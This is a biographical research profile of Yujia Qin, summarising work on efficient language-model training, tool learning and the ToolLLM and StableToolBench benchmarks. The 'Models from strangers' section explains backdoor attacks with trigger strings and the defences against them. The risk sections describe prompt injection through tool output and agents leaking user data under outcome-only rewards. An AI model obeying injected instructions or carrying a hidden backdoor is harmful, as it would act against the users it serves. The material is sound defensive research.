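# Yujia Qin: from language-model research at Tsinghua to AI agents at ByteDance

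## Education at Tsinghua and research on pre-trained language models, 2016 to 2022

Yujia Qin (秦禹嘉) is a Chinese artificial-intelligence researcher who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and joined ByteDance Seed, ByteDance's research division for foundation models, in July 2024. Qin is best known as first author of two 2023 papers on language models that operate software tools. One is a survey of the subject, and the other, ToolLLM, is about training a model to call thousands of real web services. AI agents now depend on this kind of tool use, and Qin's later work at ByteDance is about agents. Qin's earlier research, from the first years of the doctorate, was on making large language models more efficient to train and to adapt to new tasks.

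Nearly all the public evidence about Qin's work consists of papers with several authors, sometimes twenty. In this field, the first author listed has normally done most of the work, and an asterisk marks people who share that place, so claims about Qin's contribution to a paper depend on Qin's position in the list. Papers by other people named Yujia Qin can also be mistaken for Qin's. The csauthors.net bibliography *Yujia Qin* lists at least 66 papers since 2012 under one person, including a study of where the Italian locust might live in China that was published four years before Qin entered university.

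The parameters of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts. A pre-trained language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of general text, usually by predicting hidden or following words, which requires no human labels. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. An API (application programming interface) is a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, acting and reacting to the results. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the outcomes of its own attempts.

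### From electronic engineering to language models

On a homepage last updated in July 2022, Qin lists a bachelor's degree in electronic information science and technology, from 2016 to 2020, followed by a doctorate in computer science. Qin began to change fields halfway through the first degree, joining THUNLP, Tsinghua's natural language processing group, in May 2018 under Zhiyuan Liu, who later supervised the doctorate. In the summer of 2019 Qin was a research intern with Xiang Ren at the University of Southern California, and then wrote a bachelor's thesis under Ji Wu in another Tsinghua laboratory. From May to September 2020 Qin interned in the pattern recognition group of Tencent's WeChat, hosted by Peng Li and Yankai Lin. The homepage lists no other study or work in the United States, and profiles that place Qin at Stanford or Berkeley are wrong.

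As an undergraduate, Qin was equal first author of two papers. Qin and Fanchao Qi added sememes, which are hand-catalogued minimal units of meaning, to recurrent neural networks, an older kind of language network. In Ren's group, Qin and Ziqi Wang worked on a system that turns a person's written reason for a label into a rule for labelling more examples. Both methods put human knowledge into a model when training data was scarce.

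In 2022, Qin's homepage gave 2025 as the expected end of the doctorate. A later version dates the doctorate from 2020 to 2024 and lists work at ByteDance from July 2024. The doctorate more likely ended in 2024, because the 2025 date was a forecast and 2024 fits the start of the ByteDance job.

Two other organisations connected with Qin's papers grew out of THUNLP, whose senior members include Liu and Maosong Sun. OpenBMB is an open-source community for large models, and ModelBest is a Beijing start-up that supports it. Ning Ding, a fellow student, said in a Tsinghua SIGS news item, *Hai-Tao Zheng's team makes new progress in large-scale pre-trained language models*, that the OpenBMB team wanted efficient tools for every stage of working with such models. Qin's tie to THUNLP is documented from 2018 on, and OpenBMB hosts the software for several later papers that Qin co-authored. Qin's homepage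 traces a career from Tsinghua to ByteDance and lists no post at ModelBest.

Qin's papers share many co-authors. Liu and Sun are senior authors on most of them. Yankai Lin, who hosted Qin's internship at WeChat, remained a collaborator afterward and had moved to Renmin University by the time of *Exploring the Impact of Model Scaling on Parameter-efficient Tuning* (Su, Chan and colleagues, 2023), on which Lin and Qin are both middle authors. Cheng Qian, a Tsinghua undergraduate until 2024, shared first authorship with Qin in 2022 and later led a paper about models that write their own tools. Shihao Liang and Yining Ye are co-authors on later work. Qin's author page in the ACL Anthology, the archive of computational-linguistics papers, lists Liang on a 2023 paper about web search and both of them on RepoAgent, a 2024 system that writes software documentation.

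### A small model as teacher of a large one

ERICA (2021), Qin's first paper on pre-trained models as sole first author, added a training objective meant to improve how a model represents entities in a text, such as people and places, and the relations between them. Most of the papers that followed were about reducing the resources that models need.

In 2021, laboratories generally trained larger language models from random parameters, even if they already had a smaller model trained on the same text. In *Knowledge Inheritance for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Lin and colleagues (2021) asked whether the smaller model could shorten the training. They used knowledge distillation, in which one model (the "student") is trained to match the predictions of another (the "teacher"). Engineers normally use distillation for compression, with a large teacher and a small student. Knowledge Inheritance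 instead uses a small teacher and a large student, as computer-vision researchers had already done for single tasks.

For each passage of training text, the program hides some words, and the small model outputs a probability for every word in the vocabulary at each gap. The large model does the same. The program then computes two errors for the large model. One, L_self, measures how far its prediction was from the word that really stood there. The other, L_KI, measures how far its probabilities lie from the small model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. A weight α, the "inheritance rate", combines them:

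L = (1 − α) · L_self + α · L_KI

The second term helps because the small model's output shows the right answer and how plausible other words would have been in the gap.

The weight α falls linearly and reaches zero partway through training, after which the large model trains on the text alone. The weight falls because a larger model eventually outperforms its teacher, and imitation then holds it back. Qin and colleagues tested this by giving the two errors equal weight throughout training, and the model began well but ended up worse than it did with the falling weight. Removing the teacher abruptly did not work either, because the error tended to rise afterward.

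In the main experiment, the teacher was a 125-million-parameter version of RoBERTa, a widely used language model of the time, and the student was a version with 355 million parameters. Both trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.4 billion word pieces in total. Their performance was measured by perplexity, which can be read as the number of words a model is choosing among when it makes a prediction, so lower is better. When training with the teacher ended at step 40,000, the student had reached a perplexity of 4.28, compared with 4.60 for an identical model trained alone. The model trained alone needed roughly 55,000 steps to reach 4.28, so the teacher saved about 15,000 steps, which matches the reported saving of about 27.3%.

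The 27.3% saving assumes that the small model's predictions for the whole corpus have been computed and stored beforehand. If the small model runs alongside the large one, the saving drops to about 18.7%. Storage was a minor obstacle, because keeping only the ten most probable words at each gap, out of some 50,000, worked nearly as well as keeping them all. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the small model, which the method assumes already exists. The 27.3% figure also describes only one point in the run. On GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, the taught model led the untaught one by 68.8 to 61.8 on average after 5,000 steps, but by only 86.1 to 85.5 after the full 125,000. Most of the benefit was therefore faster training, though the final perplexity was also a little better, at 3.41 against 3.58.

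Some of the side experiments in Knowledge Inheritance have more practical interest than the main result. A teacher model trained on half the corpus could teach a student on the other half about as well as a teacher trained on the student's own half, provided both halves came from the same kind of text. The researchers concluded that organisations could pass on what their models had learned without exposing either the data or the parameters. The method helped most where text was scarce. When they adapted a general model to computer-science papers with only 20 million word pieces, perplexity was 4.07 without a teacher and 3.37 with a small specialist one.

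According to the paper's acknowledgments, Qin and Lin designed the methods and experiments; Qin, Jing Yi and Jiajie Zhang ran the experiments; and Qin, Lin and Xu Han wrote the text.

Like distillation, bert2BERT (2022), on which Qin was the fifth of ten authors, avoids training a large model from scratch. It initializes the larger model with a smaller one's parameters. Qin and colleagues point out that reusing parameters puts strict demands on the architecture of both models, while distillation only needs the outputs. ELLE (2022), with Qin and Zhang as equal first authors, addresses the related problem of keeping a model current without training a replacement. It enlarges an existing model as new kinds of text arrive, while preserving what the model already computes.

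### Adapting a model by changing very little of it

A laboratory may adapt a pre-trained model hundreds of times, and full fine-tuning produces a complete new copy for every task. For a model with ten billion parameters and fifty tasks, that means storing 500 billion parameters. By early 2022, researchers had proposed many methods, under many names, for training only a small part of the model. *Delta Tuning* (Ding, Qin et al., 2022) put these methods into one framework and compared them. Ning Ding and Qin are equal first authors, and Qin led the experiments.

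The name "delta tuning" comes from Δ, the mathematical symbol for a difference. The delta is ΔΘ = Θ′ − Θ, where Θ is the model's parameters before adaptation and Θ′ is the parameters after it. Full fine-tuning produces a delta as large as the model itself. Delta tuning, which most researchers call parameter-efficient tuning, produces a far smaller one because it typically freezes more than 99% of the parameters.

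Addition-based methods insert new parameters and train only those. Adapters, for example, are small extra layers between the existing ones, and prompt tuning places a few trainable vectors in front of the input. Specification-based methods train only some of the existing parameters, such as the bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its output. Reparameterization-based methods express the change to the model's parameters in a more compact form. LoRA, the best-known of these, writes the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and an inner width of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train a million.

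The experiments covered more than 100 language tasks. In the broad comparison, which used a smaller model, full fine-tuning had the best average score and prompt tuning scored below the other methods. All the methods improved as the model grew, and the differences between them shrank sharply. With a large enough model, according to Ding's account for Tsinghua SIGS, training less than 0.008% of the parameters gave promising results. That would be fewer than 800,000 parameters in a ten-billion-parameter model. Ding also reports that different methods work better in combination, and that a delta trained for one task can help with another. The methods also save memory during training, because the computer does not need to store gradients and optimiser records for frozen parameters.

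*Delta Tuning* offers two theoretical frameworks to explain why such small changes should be enough. One treats adaptation as a search that can succeed within a small region of the space of possible parameters. The other uses optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system, and treats the delta as a controller acting on a fixed model. These frameworks organise the evidence more than they prove that a given method will work on a given task.

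Qin pursued the first idea in a separate project on the "intrinsic task subspace", with Xiaozhi Wang as equal first author. They compressed the trained prompts of many tasks into one shared space of few dimensions, then adapted the model to other tasks by tuning only within that space. Tuning this small number of parameters recovered most of the performance of ordinary prompt tuning, though less on tasks not used to find the space. In a 2022 paper on mode connectivity, Qin, Cheng Qian and Jing Yi, as equal first authors, studied whether two separately adapted copies of a model can be joined by a path along which performance stays good. In 2023 Qin, as first author, drew on such paths to argue that old task-specific weights still partly fit a pre-trained model after developers update it, and that developers should reuse those weights as a starting point.

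The models in this work were small by present standards; the largest in the Knowledge Inheritance experiments had about a billion parameters. The finding about size did hold up in a follow-up by Su and colleagues, who tested three pre-trained models on 11 tasks. They found that in larger models, the position of the trainable parameters mattered less, and fewer of them were needed to match full fine-tuning. Parameter-efficient tuning is now a common technique, mostly in the form of LoRA, and research on it continues. A review, *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Pretrained Language Models*, appeared in 2026.

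### Models from strangers

All this reuse assumes that the model and the data used to adapt it are what they appear to be. Qin wrote two papers in 2022 on cases where this assumption fails, both with Biru Zhu of Tsinghua's School of Software as equal first author. *Pass off Fish Eyes for Pearls* (Zhu, Qin et al., 2022) showed how an attacker can fool the quick tests developers use to choose among pre-trained models.

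The other paper is about defending against backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a small number of altered examples to the training data. Each example contains a trigger, such as a rare string of letters, and a label chosen by the attacker. A review classifier trained on this data handles ordinary reviews normally, so routine testing doesn't reveal the attack, but it rates any review containing the string as positive.

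Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-Fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-Trained Language Models*, observed that a pre-trained model trained on poisoned data first learns the main features of the real task, and learns the link between trigger and label only later, as it begins to overfit. If training stays in the earlier phase, which they call moderate fitting, the model should do the task and ignore the trigger. They tried three ways of keeping it there: reducing the capacity available for adaptation, training for fewer passes over the data, and lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. The first method relates to Qin's other work on parameter-efficient tuning, which limits capacity by design.

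The restrictions were effective against several representative attacks on language models while keeping satisfactory performance on the original task, and Zhu and colleagues also tried them on an image model. The defence is appealing because a developer need not find the poisoned examples or even know that there are any. However, it depends on the model learning the task before it learns the attacker's trigger. An attacker could narrow that gap by poisoning a larger share of the data or picking a trigger that the model learns as early as the task.

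Careful fine-tuning also does not deal with a backdoor that was in the model before the developer downloaded it. *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a sequel with Qin as fourth of ten authors, addresses this problem. The method continues pre-training the suspect model on a little plain text, with an added penalty designed to erase the backdoor. On a poisoned version of BERT, an early pre-trained model from Google, it reduced the attack's average success rate over three datasets from 99.88% to 8.10%.

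## The 2023 paper on tool learning and the risks it describes

In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Qin started a project with Shengding Hu, Yankai Lin, Zhiyuan Liu and Maosong Sun on tool learning, which means getting a pre-trained model to choose and operate external tools, such as search engines, calculators or web services, to complete a task. Models sometimes invent facts, and their stored knowledge goes out of date. A search engine or a database can supply the information they lack.

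*Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Qin, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed this field and proposed a general framework for it. (A foundation model is a pre-trained model that may handle images as well as text.) Earlier AI systems could learn to use a few basic tools but did not apply that skill to new ones. The new language models could follow instructions and plan, but most researchers were still designing a special system for each task. WebGPT, OpenAI's 2021 model for searching the web, is one example.

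The paper went online in April 2023, and the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* published it in 2025. Qin is the first of 43 authors. Most were at Tsinghua, and others came from the University of Illinois, Carnegie Mellon, New York University, two other Beijing universities and the companies Zhihu and ModelBest. According to the contributions statement, Qin drafted or co-drafted most of the framework, led the experiments with Hu, and took part in every section.

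### A request in a loop

The framework has four parts besides the user. The tool set, T, contains the tools the system may use, which the paper mostly treats as APIs. The environment, E, is the real or simulated world where the tools run. The controller, C, is the model that decides what to do. The perceiver, P, turns feedback into a form the controller can read, sometimes just by joining texts together.

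At step t, the perceiver combines the environment's feedback, e_t, with any feedback from the user, f_t, into a summary, x_t. The controller then picks an action, a_t, with probability

p(a_t | x_t, H_t, q)

Here q is the user's request and H_t is the history, meaning all earlier summaries and actions. Qin and colleagues split this probability into a choice of tool and a choice of what to do with it:

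p(a_t | x_t, H_t, q) = Σ_i p(a_t | T_i, x_t, H_t, q) · p(T_i | x_t, H_t, q)

The last factor is the chance of picking tool T_i, the factor before it is the chance of a particular action with that tool, and the sum runs over all the tools.

The paper's example is a user who wants to book a flight to Beijing next week. The controller works out the destination and dates, picks the airline reservation system and enters them there. If there are no seats, the reservation system reports this, the perceiver passes it on as x_1, and the controller chooses again with the failed attempt in its history. It might ask the user whether the following week would work. The user's answer arrives as f_2, becomes part of the next summary, and leads to a new search. The loop repeats until the controller has completed the task.

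Without the summaries, the formula describes an ordinary language model, which predicts text from earlier text. Tool learning therefore adds information from the outside world to the model's input. In the formula, the user's request has no more authority than the text a tool sends back, a weakness attackers can exploit.

The paper also sorts tools by how people operate them. Physical tools include robots and sensors, graphical tools include browsers and Photoshop, and program-based tools include code libraries and APIs. Qin and colleagues argue that a model can in principle operate all of them through a suitable intermediary. Graphical tools were difficult in 2023 because the available test environments allowed only preset mouse actions and common keyboard commands. The team expected models that handle both images and text to suit these tools best. Qin later worked on such models at ByteDance.

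### Planning and training

A controller has to identify what the user wants and what each tool does. Requests are often vague, and the paper suggests clarifying questions as one remedy. Developers can explain the tools in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt only describes the tool, such as a weather API that takes a city and a number of days and returns the temperature, wind and precipitation. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples. Prompts are easy to rewrite when a tool changes, but weaker models follow them badly, and a large tool set will not fit into one prompt. The system can instead search for a few relevant tools first, or developers can fine-tune the model on examples.

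Qin and colleagues distinguish two ways of planning. In "introspective" reasoning, the model writes the whole plan before seeing any results. In a method called PAL, for example, the model writes a Python program, which an interpreter then runs. In "extrospective" reasoning, the model plans a step, looks at the result and plans the next, as in the flight example. This is slower to set up but handles unexpected results better. Most existing research covered either several steps with one tool or one step with a choice of tools, and Qin and colleagues identify tasks that need both several steps and a choice of tools as a gap.

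Training from demonstrations uses requests paired with the actions a person took, written a*. It adjusts the controller's parameters, θ, to maximise the average of

∏_t p_θ(a*_t | x_t, H_t, q)

which is the probability that the model would take every step the person took. WebGPT learned in this way from people searching the web. Recording people is expensive, so researchers also let models produce examples. Toolformer, a 2023 system, generated its own from a handful written by people, and its developers filtered out the poor ones.

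Training from feedback usually means reinforcement learning, which here maximises the expected reward, E[R(a_0, …, a_T)]. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the reward depends on how closely the model's purchase resembles a person's. People can also rate the model's behaviour. Developers often save raters' time by training a second model to predict their ratings, but this can pass the raters' biases on to the first model.

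### Eighteen tools and two models

Qin and colleagues tested how well two OpenAI models could use 18 tools, from a calculator to a 3D modelling engine, with prompting alone and no additional training for the test. One model was text-davinci-003, and the other was ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Where a task was possible without the tool, the researchers also measured how well the models did without it.

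Six of the tools came with existing test sets. For the other twelve, the researchers mostly wrote a few requests, had ChatGPT generate more, and removed the bad ones by hand. On these new sets, a task normally counted as solved if human judges found all the API calls accurate and the result reasonable. Slide-making was judged more loosely, by the share of calls that ran without errors. The table gives selected scores out of 100, with text-davinci-003 first and ChatGPT second.

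| Tool | Test items | No tool | Description only | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 100 | – | 39.0 / 92.0 | 99.0 / 99.0 |
| Map | 129 | – | 58.1 / 29.7 | 86.8 / 86.8 |
| Table processing | 117 | 54.8 / 60.9 | 60.7 / 73.0 | 85.2 / 92.2 |
| Calculator | 266 | 85.3 / 91.7 | 81.6 / 74.1 | 92.5 / 92.5 |
| Wikipedia | 200 | 33.5 / 34.5 | 28.5 / 8.5 | 35.5 / 19.0 |
| Online shopping | 100 | – | 38.4 / 42.0 | 37.1 / 35.9 |
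| Knowledge graphs | 64 | – | 42.2 / 7.8 | 46.9 / 14.1 |

A few examples were often enough, and on weather questions they raised text-davinci-003's score from 39 to 99. But a tool could lower a model's score when the model was given only a description of it. ChatGPT solved 91.7% of the arithmetic problems on its own and 74.1% with a calculator it had only a description of. On the Wikipedia questions, ChatGPT scored 34.5 without the tool and 19.0 with the tool and examples, an exception to Qin and colleagues' conclusion that tools with examples consistently beat no tools.

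Both models did poorly with knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. The researchers attribute this to the model having to write executable code, in this case a database query. They see such failures as a reason to train models to use tools, which became Qin's next project. The scores are rough because some test sets were tiny (3D modelling had ten questions), and the different measures make it hard to compare the tools. Both models are long out of date.

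The 2024 review *Tool Learning with Large Language Models* describes the 2023 paper as foundational. *Challenges and Advances in Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Lin, 2024), a Chinese-language review by Qin's co-author, uses the same four parts and the same formula for the controller. It adds a discussion of how a model should manage its memory during long tasks, but has no section on safety.

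### What could go wrong

The 2023 paper on tool learning devotes much of its last ten pages to risk. Ganqu Cui drafted the main section on safety, which covers attacks, governance and trustworthiness. Qin co-drafted the passages on personalisation, conflicting information and physical tools. No talk, interview or post has been found in which Qin speaks personally about the dangers of AI, so the only record of Qin's views on the subject is in joint papers.

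On governance, Qin and colleagues ask which tools a model should have. Calculators and translators seem safe to them, but internet access or the power to make real-world decisions could spread falsehoods or lead to deaths. Models in their own experiment could already search the web and load pages. Qin and colleagues want researchers and companies to deliberate before giving a model a new tool, but they propose no test for deciding.

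They are also concerned about how a model uses its tools. Citing a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, they point out that training a model to reach a goal does not control how the model gets there. A reward like WebShop's, which is based on the final purchase, would be the same even if the agent had given the customer's address to a dozen sellers along the way. They propose that models should obey rules on tool use, but do not say who would write those rules or how to enforce them.

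The argument about trustworthiness is better supported. Qin and colleagues cite research showing that large models perform better than small ones but still cannot predict when they will be wrong. It is also hard to predict when a model will call a tool. Elsewhere Qin and colleagues argue that tool use makes models more transparent, because users can see which tools a model called. That record helps users check a result afterwards, but not predict what the model will do. The researchers want thorough discussion of how much to let such systems decide before anyone uses them in self-driving cars or clinical trials. For drones and robots, they list estimates of the model's uncertainty, fail-safe mechanisms and continuous monitoring, but don't go into detail on any of them.

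Qin and colleagues present models that make their own tools mainly as an opportunity. They imagine AI inventing a new language or a rocket design, but they don't connect this with their worries about governance. A list of approved tools offers little protection if the model can write new ones. Their demonstration also shows a small risk that they do not mention. They asked ChatGPT to turn a weather-forecast function into one that averages the temperature over the next N days. The code it wrote starts with today and leaves out the last day, whereas an earlier example in the paper counts the coming days from tomorrow. The error is easy to miss and would affect every later task that used the tool.

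The discussion of personalisation, which Chaojun Xiao and Qin drafted, describes the dangers in more detail. An assistant that gives financial advice needs to know the user's income, spending and investments. Attackers can sometimes extract private training data from a model. Large models also run on cloud servers, so users have to upload their data. The paper suggests keeping personal information on the user's own device. One way is federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. This protects data during training, but an agent that books a flight still has to give the airline the user's name and card number.

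In their section, Xiao and Qin also consider assistants that act without waiting for a request. One assistant's mistake could set off others in a chain reaction that is hard to stop. They again propose fail-safe mechanisms but do not offer a design for one.

ByteDance ran into the privacy problem in December 2025, when it and the telecoms company ZTE released a phone with a built-in AI agent. Lawfare reports that within days, the companies behind many of China's biggest apps had blocked the phone because they saw it as a serious risk to data security. The 2023 paper had left decisions about a model's tools to research communities and companies in general, but in this case the companies that owned the tools decided.

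The paper has original evidence on only one of these risks, conflicts between a model's knowledge and a tool's output. Yufei Huang and Qin drafted this part. A model's knowledge may be old or wrong, a tool may be biased, and two tools may disagree. In one trial, ChatGPT answered that Real Madrid had won football's Champions League 13 times. When given a Wikipedia passage about a 14th title, it apologised and corrected its answer. In another trial, it received the same passage together with a Bing result that gave 13. It identified the conflict but wrongly suggested that only the Bing figure might be the club's overall total, when both figures were overall totals. Qin and colleagues recommend that models detect such conflicts, check which source is reliable and show the user which one they used.

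Two conversations are thin evidence, and in the first one the tool happened to be right. A model that defers to its tools may also accept false information from them. The section on attacks describes how someone could mislead a model by altering a tool's manual or making a news service return slanted reports. Qin had studied a related problem in 2022, attacks that poison the training data. The paper recommends that models learn to scrutinise and secure their tools, and that safety research cover the tools as well as the model, but it offers no method for either. Yet an earlier section lists resistance to attack as a benefit of tools, because odd wording can confuse a language model but not a calculator.

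The paper's warning has proved more accurate than its reassurance. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. In the paper's notation, the instructions enter through the feedback e_t, and the controller may follow them as if they came from the user. In *Guarding the Age of Agents*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Bo Li says that prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) have caused automated trading agents to buy the wrong stocks. Researchers now have large test suites for prompt injections, including InjecAgent, which has 1,054 cases.

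Li recommends defences for the prompt, the agent's actions, its calls to tools and the network. The 2023 paper contains one idea of this sort, though it is in a section Xuanhe Zhou drafted on databases and other complex systems. A separate program uses formal logic to check that each call is legal and reasonable before the tool runs it. Such a checker could stop a malformed order. To stop a well-formed order for the wrong shares, it would also need to compare the order with what the user had authorised.

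## Building and testing models that use tools, 2023 to mid-2024

OpenAI trained WebGPT to search the web by copying people, but kept the interface, data and trained models private. Qin, Cai and colleagues (2023) built a public Chinese-language counterpart, *WebCPM*. Qin, the first of 15 authors, led the data collection with Zihan Cai, ran the experiments with four others and wrote the paper.

The team hired 23 people experienced with search engines and had them answer long, open-ended questions modelled on ones from Reddit, such as what crop circles are and how they form. They worked in a text-only version of Bing with ten possible actions, including searching, opening a page, scrolling and quoting a passage. The interface recorded these actions, and each person then wrote an answer from the quoted passages. Inspectors discarded about a quarter of the material, leaving 5,500 questions with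 answers, 15,372 quoted passages and 125,954 actions (about 23 per question).

Qin and colleagues used the recordings to train one model to choose the next action, another to write search queries and a third to pick passages. A fourth model wrote the answer, and its training examples included some irrelevant passages so that it would learn to ignore them. In the final test, judges preferred the system's answer to the human one 19.0% of the time and rated the two equal 13.5% of the time, so the system did at least as well as a person in 32.5% of cases. That figure rose to 45.5% when the fourth model received passages that people had found, and fell to 25.5% when the passages came from a single search on the original question. Better searching would have closed part of the gap, but the system lost more than half the comparisons even with passages found by people.

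WebCPM covered only one tool, but by April 2023 OpenBMB also had BMTools, an open-source toolkit for connecting models to many tools. OpenBMB describes it as an attempt at an academic version of ChatGPT plugins, the add-ons that linked ChatGPT to outside services. A developer runs the tools on a local server and gives the model an address for each one. BMTools also supported Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two early programs in which a language model sets its own subtasks.

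### ToolLLM: 16,000 APIs and a search tree

The 2023 experiments with 18 tools had used OpenAI's closed models. Open models such as Meta's LLaMA were much worse at using tools. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) set out to close this gap with training data. The paper has 19 authors, with Qin and Shihao Liang as equal first authors. The project produced a dataset (ToolBench), a model trained on it (ToolLLaMA) and an automatic judge (ToolEval).

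The APIs came from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers offer services such as weather data, sports results and hotel listings. A tool there can contain several APIs. The team downloaded the documentation of 10,853 tools with 53,190 APIs, tested the APIs, and dropped those that failed, responded slowly or returned useless data. That left 3,451 tools with 16,464 APIs.

ChatGPT wrote the requests for ToolBench, whereas people had written the questions for WebCPM. A program picked a few APIs and gave ChatGPT their documentation and three example requests written by experts. ChatGPT then wrote new requests and listed the APIs that each one needed. Randomly chosen tools rarely make sense together, so for requests with several tools, the program picked two to five from the same RapidAPI category or collection. The process produced nearly 200,000 requests.

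ChatGPT also had to solve them, by calling the real APIs. The usual method at the time was ReACT, in which a model writes a short thought before each action and works in a single chain. In pilot tests, one early mistake could trap the model in a loop of faulty calls, or lead it to call APIs that did not exist. Even GPT-4 often failed. Qin and colleagues replaced the chain with a tree, in a method they called DFSDT (depth-first search-based decision tree). The model follows one path as far as it can. If it gives up, the program returns to an earlier point and has it try something else.

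One of the team's sample requests shows how this works. A user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and hold a party for it. The user asks for cat facts and basketball news as inspiration for the name, and for a hotel near home in downtown Houston. The hotel tool has three functions, two of them labelled "Deprecated", which means that the provider is retiring them. The paper contains no recorded run of this request, but under the rules of the method one could go as follows:

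1. The model calls the cat tool and receives a fact.
2. It calls the news tool and receives basketball headlines.
3. It calls the deprecated function for listing hotels, and the server returns an error.
4. The model calls a special "Finish" function with the option to give up and restart. The program goes back to the point after step 2, shows the model the action that failed and tells it to choose a different one.
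5. The model calls the hotel tool's location search, finds a hotel and calls "Finish" again, this time with an answer.

The cat fact and the headlines are still in the history at step 5, so the model doesn't have to fetch them again. But going back restores only the model's history, so if the call in step 3 had booked a room before the error, the booking would remain. This matters a good deal for an agent that spends money, but little for one that only looks up facts.

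A standard tree search generates several options at every step and ranks them, which takes many extra calls to the model. Qin and colleagues found that the first option was usually the best. Their program therefore follows the first option and generates another only after a failure, so on an easy request it needs no more calls than a single chain of steps.

With ChatGPT as the model, the single chain completed 35.3% of requests and the tree 63.8%. Some of that gain could have come from making more attempts, so the team also reran the single chain until it had cost as much as the tree, which raised its rate to 44.5%. The tree's lead was largest on requests that combined tools from one collection, where it completed 62.8%, compared with 34.6% for the repeated chain. The team kept only the successful solutions, 126,486 in all, as training data.

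### ToolLLaMA and its scores

ToolLLaMA is a seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, fine-tuned on these solutions. The team doubled the length of text it could handle because API responses can be very long. The documentation of 16,464 APIs still would not fit, so they trained a separate, smaller model as a retriever. It converts the request and each API's documentation into lists of numbers and selects the APIs whose numbers are most similar to the request's. Its first choice scored an average of 78.0 out of 100 on a standard ranking measure, compared with 49.6 for a general-purpose OpenAI model and 18.5 for keyword matching.

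A request can be fulfilled in many ways, and live APIs return different data from day to day, so Qin and colleagues could not write an answer key. Their evaluator, ToolEval, uses ChatGPT to judge the results. The pass rate is the share of requests that a model completes within a limited budget. For the win rate, ChatGPT compares a model's solution with one that ChatGPT produced in a single chain of steps, and a score above 50 means the model did better. ChatGPT judged each case at least four times, and the majority verdict counted. The team reported that ToolEval agreed with human judges 87.1% of the time on passes and 80.3% on wins. They also found that human experts often disagreed with each other about which solution was better.

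The table gives average scores over six groups of test requests, some of which involved tools or whole categories missing from ToolLLaMA's training data. Each model received the APIs relevant to the request.

| Model | Pass rate, chain | Pass rate, tree | Win rate, chain | Win rate, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.2 | 71.1 | 64.4 | 70.4 |
| ChatGPT | 40.2 | 64.8 | – | 64.3 |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0 | 66.7 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
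| text-davinci-003 | 16.5 | 43.1 | 33.2 | 46.3 |
| Claude 2 | 6.8 | 22.6 | 34.4 | 43.5 |
| Vicuna, Alpaca | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Vicuna and Alpaca, versions of LLaMA trained for conversation, had pass rates of zero, so ToolLLaMA's ability came from the new data. ToolLLaMA nearly matched ChatGPT, whose outputs it was trained on, only when it used the tree; with a single chain, it was 11 points behind. When the retriever chose the APIs, ToolLLaMA's pass rate rose slightly, to 67.3, apparently because the retriever sometimes found better APIs than the ones ChatGPT had listed.

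A model could pass without doing what the user asked. If the judge considered a request impossible, the model could pass by giving up. It could also pass on a possible request if it had tried all the APIs and none had returned anything useful. These rules are reasonable when the tools may be broken, but they make the score depend heavily on the judge's opinion of the request.

### Broken APIs and an unreliable judge

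Within months, researchers at Tsinghua could not reproduce some of the scores. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *StableToolBench* and built a replacement benchmark. Qin is the fifth of the paper's nine authors, who also include Liang, Zhiyuan Liu and Maosong Sun, so four of ToolLLM's authors worked on it, including its two first authors. On one group of test requests, ToolLLaMA with the tree passed 57.0% originally but 34.0% in the new run, while ChatGPT with the tree fell only from 54.5% to 53.2%.

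One cause was the APIs. When Guo and colleagues called all 16,464, only 44.4% worked. Some had disappeared, changed their parameters or begun to require authorisation. Others, about a quarter of all the APIs, failed because ToolBench had processed their documentation incorrectly, and Guo and colleagues then fixed those errors.

The other cause was ToolEval's judge. Guo and colleagues ran ChatGPT on the same 200 requests three times with a chain and three times with a tree. The judge marked almost the same number of requests as solved, 16 to 20 in the chain runs and 17 to 22 in the tree runs, but the pass rates were 31.5% to 37.5% for the chain and 46.5% to 55.0% for the tree. Most of that gap arose because the judge marked 54 to 68 requests as impossible in the tree runs and only 23 to 40 in the chain runs, although the requests were identical. On a small sample that people had labelled,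 the judge was right 65% of the time about whether a request was possible, and 56% of the time about which of two solutions was better, a comparison that guessing would get right about half the time.

StableToolBench keeps ToolBench's requests but places a virtual server between the model and the APIs. The server first checks about 165,000 saved responses for the same call. If it finds none, it tries the real API. If that fails too, GPT-4 Turbo generates a plausible reply from the API's documentation and up to five real responses. The server saves each new response, so later identical calls get the same result. To keep the judge's verdicts on which requests were possible from varying, Guo and colleagues had three models assess the requests once, and kept 765 of the original 1,100. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the answers.

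The scores became much steadier. When the researchers disabled half of the working tools, ChatGPT's score with the tree went from 68.1 to 67.3, which is within the normal variation. The tree still beat the chain on the stricter test, with ChatGPT averaging 63.0 with a tree and 46.6 with a chain in the main results. ToolLLaMA was no longer nearly level with ChatGPT. It scored 33.9 with a chain and 46.6 with a tree, so it needed the tree to match ChatGPT's score with a chain.

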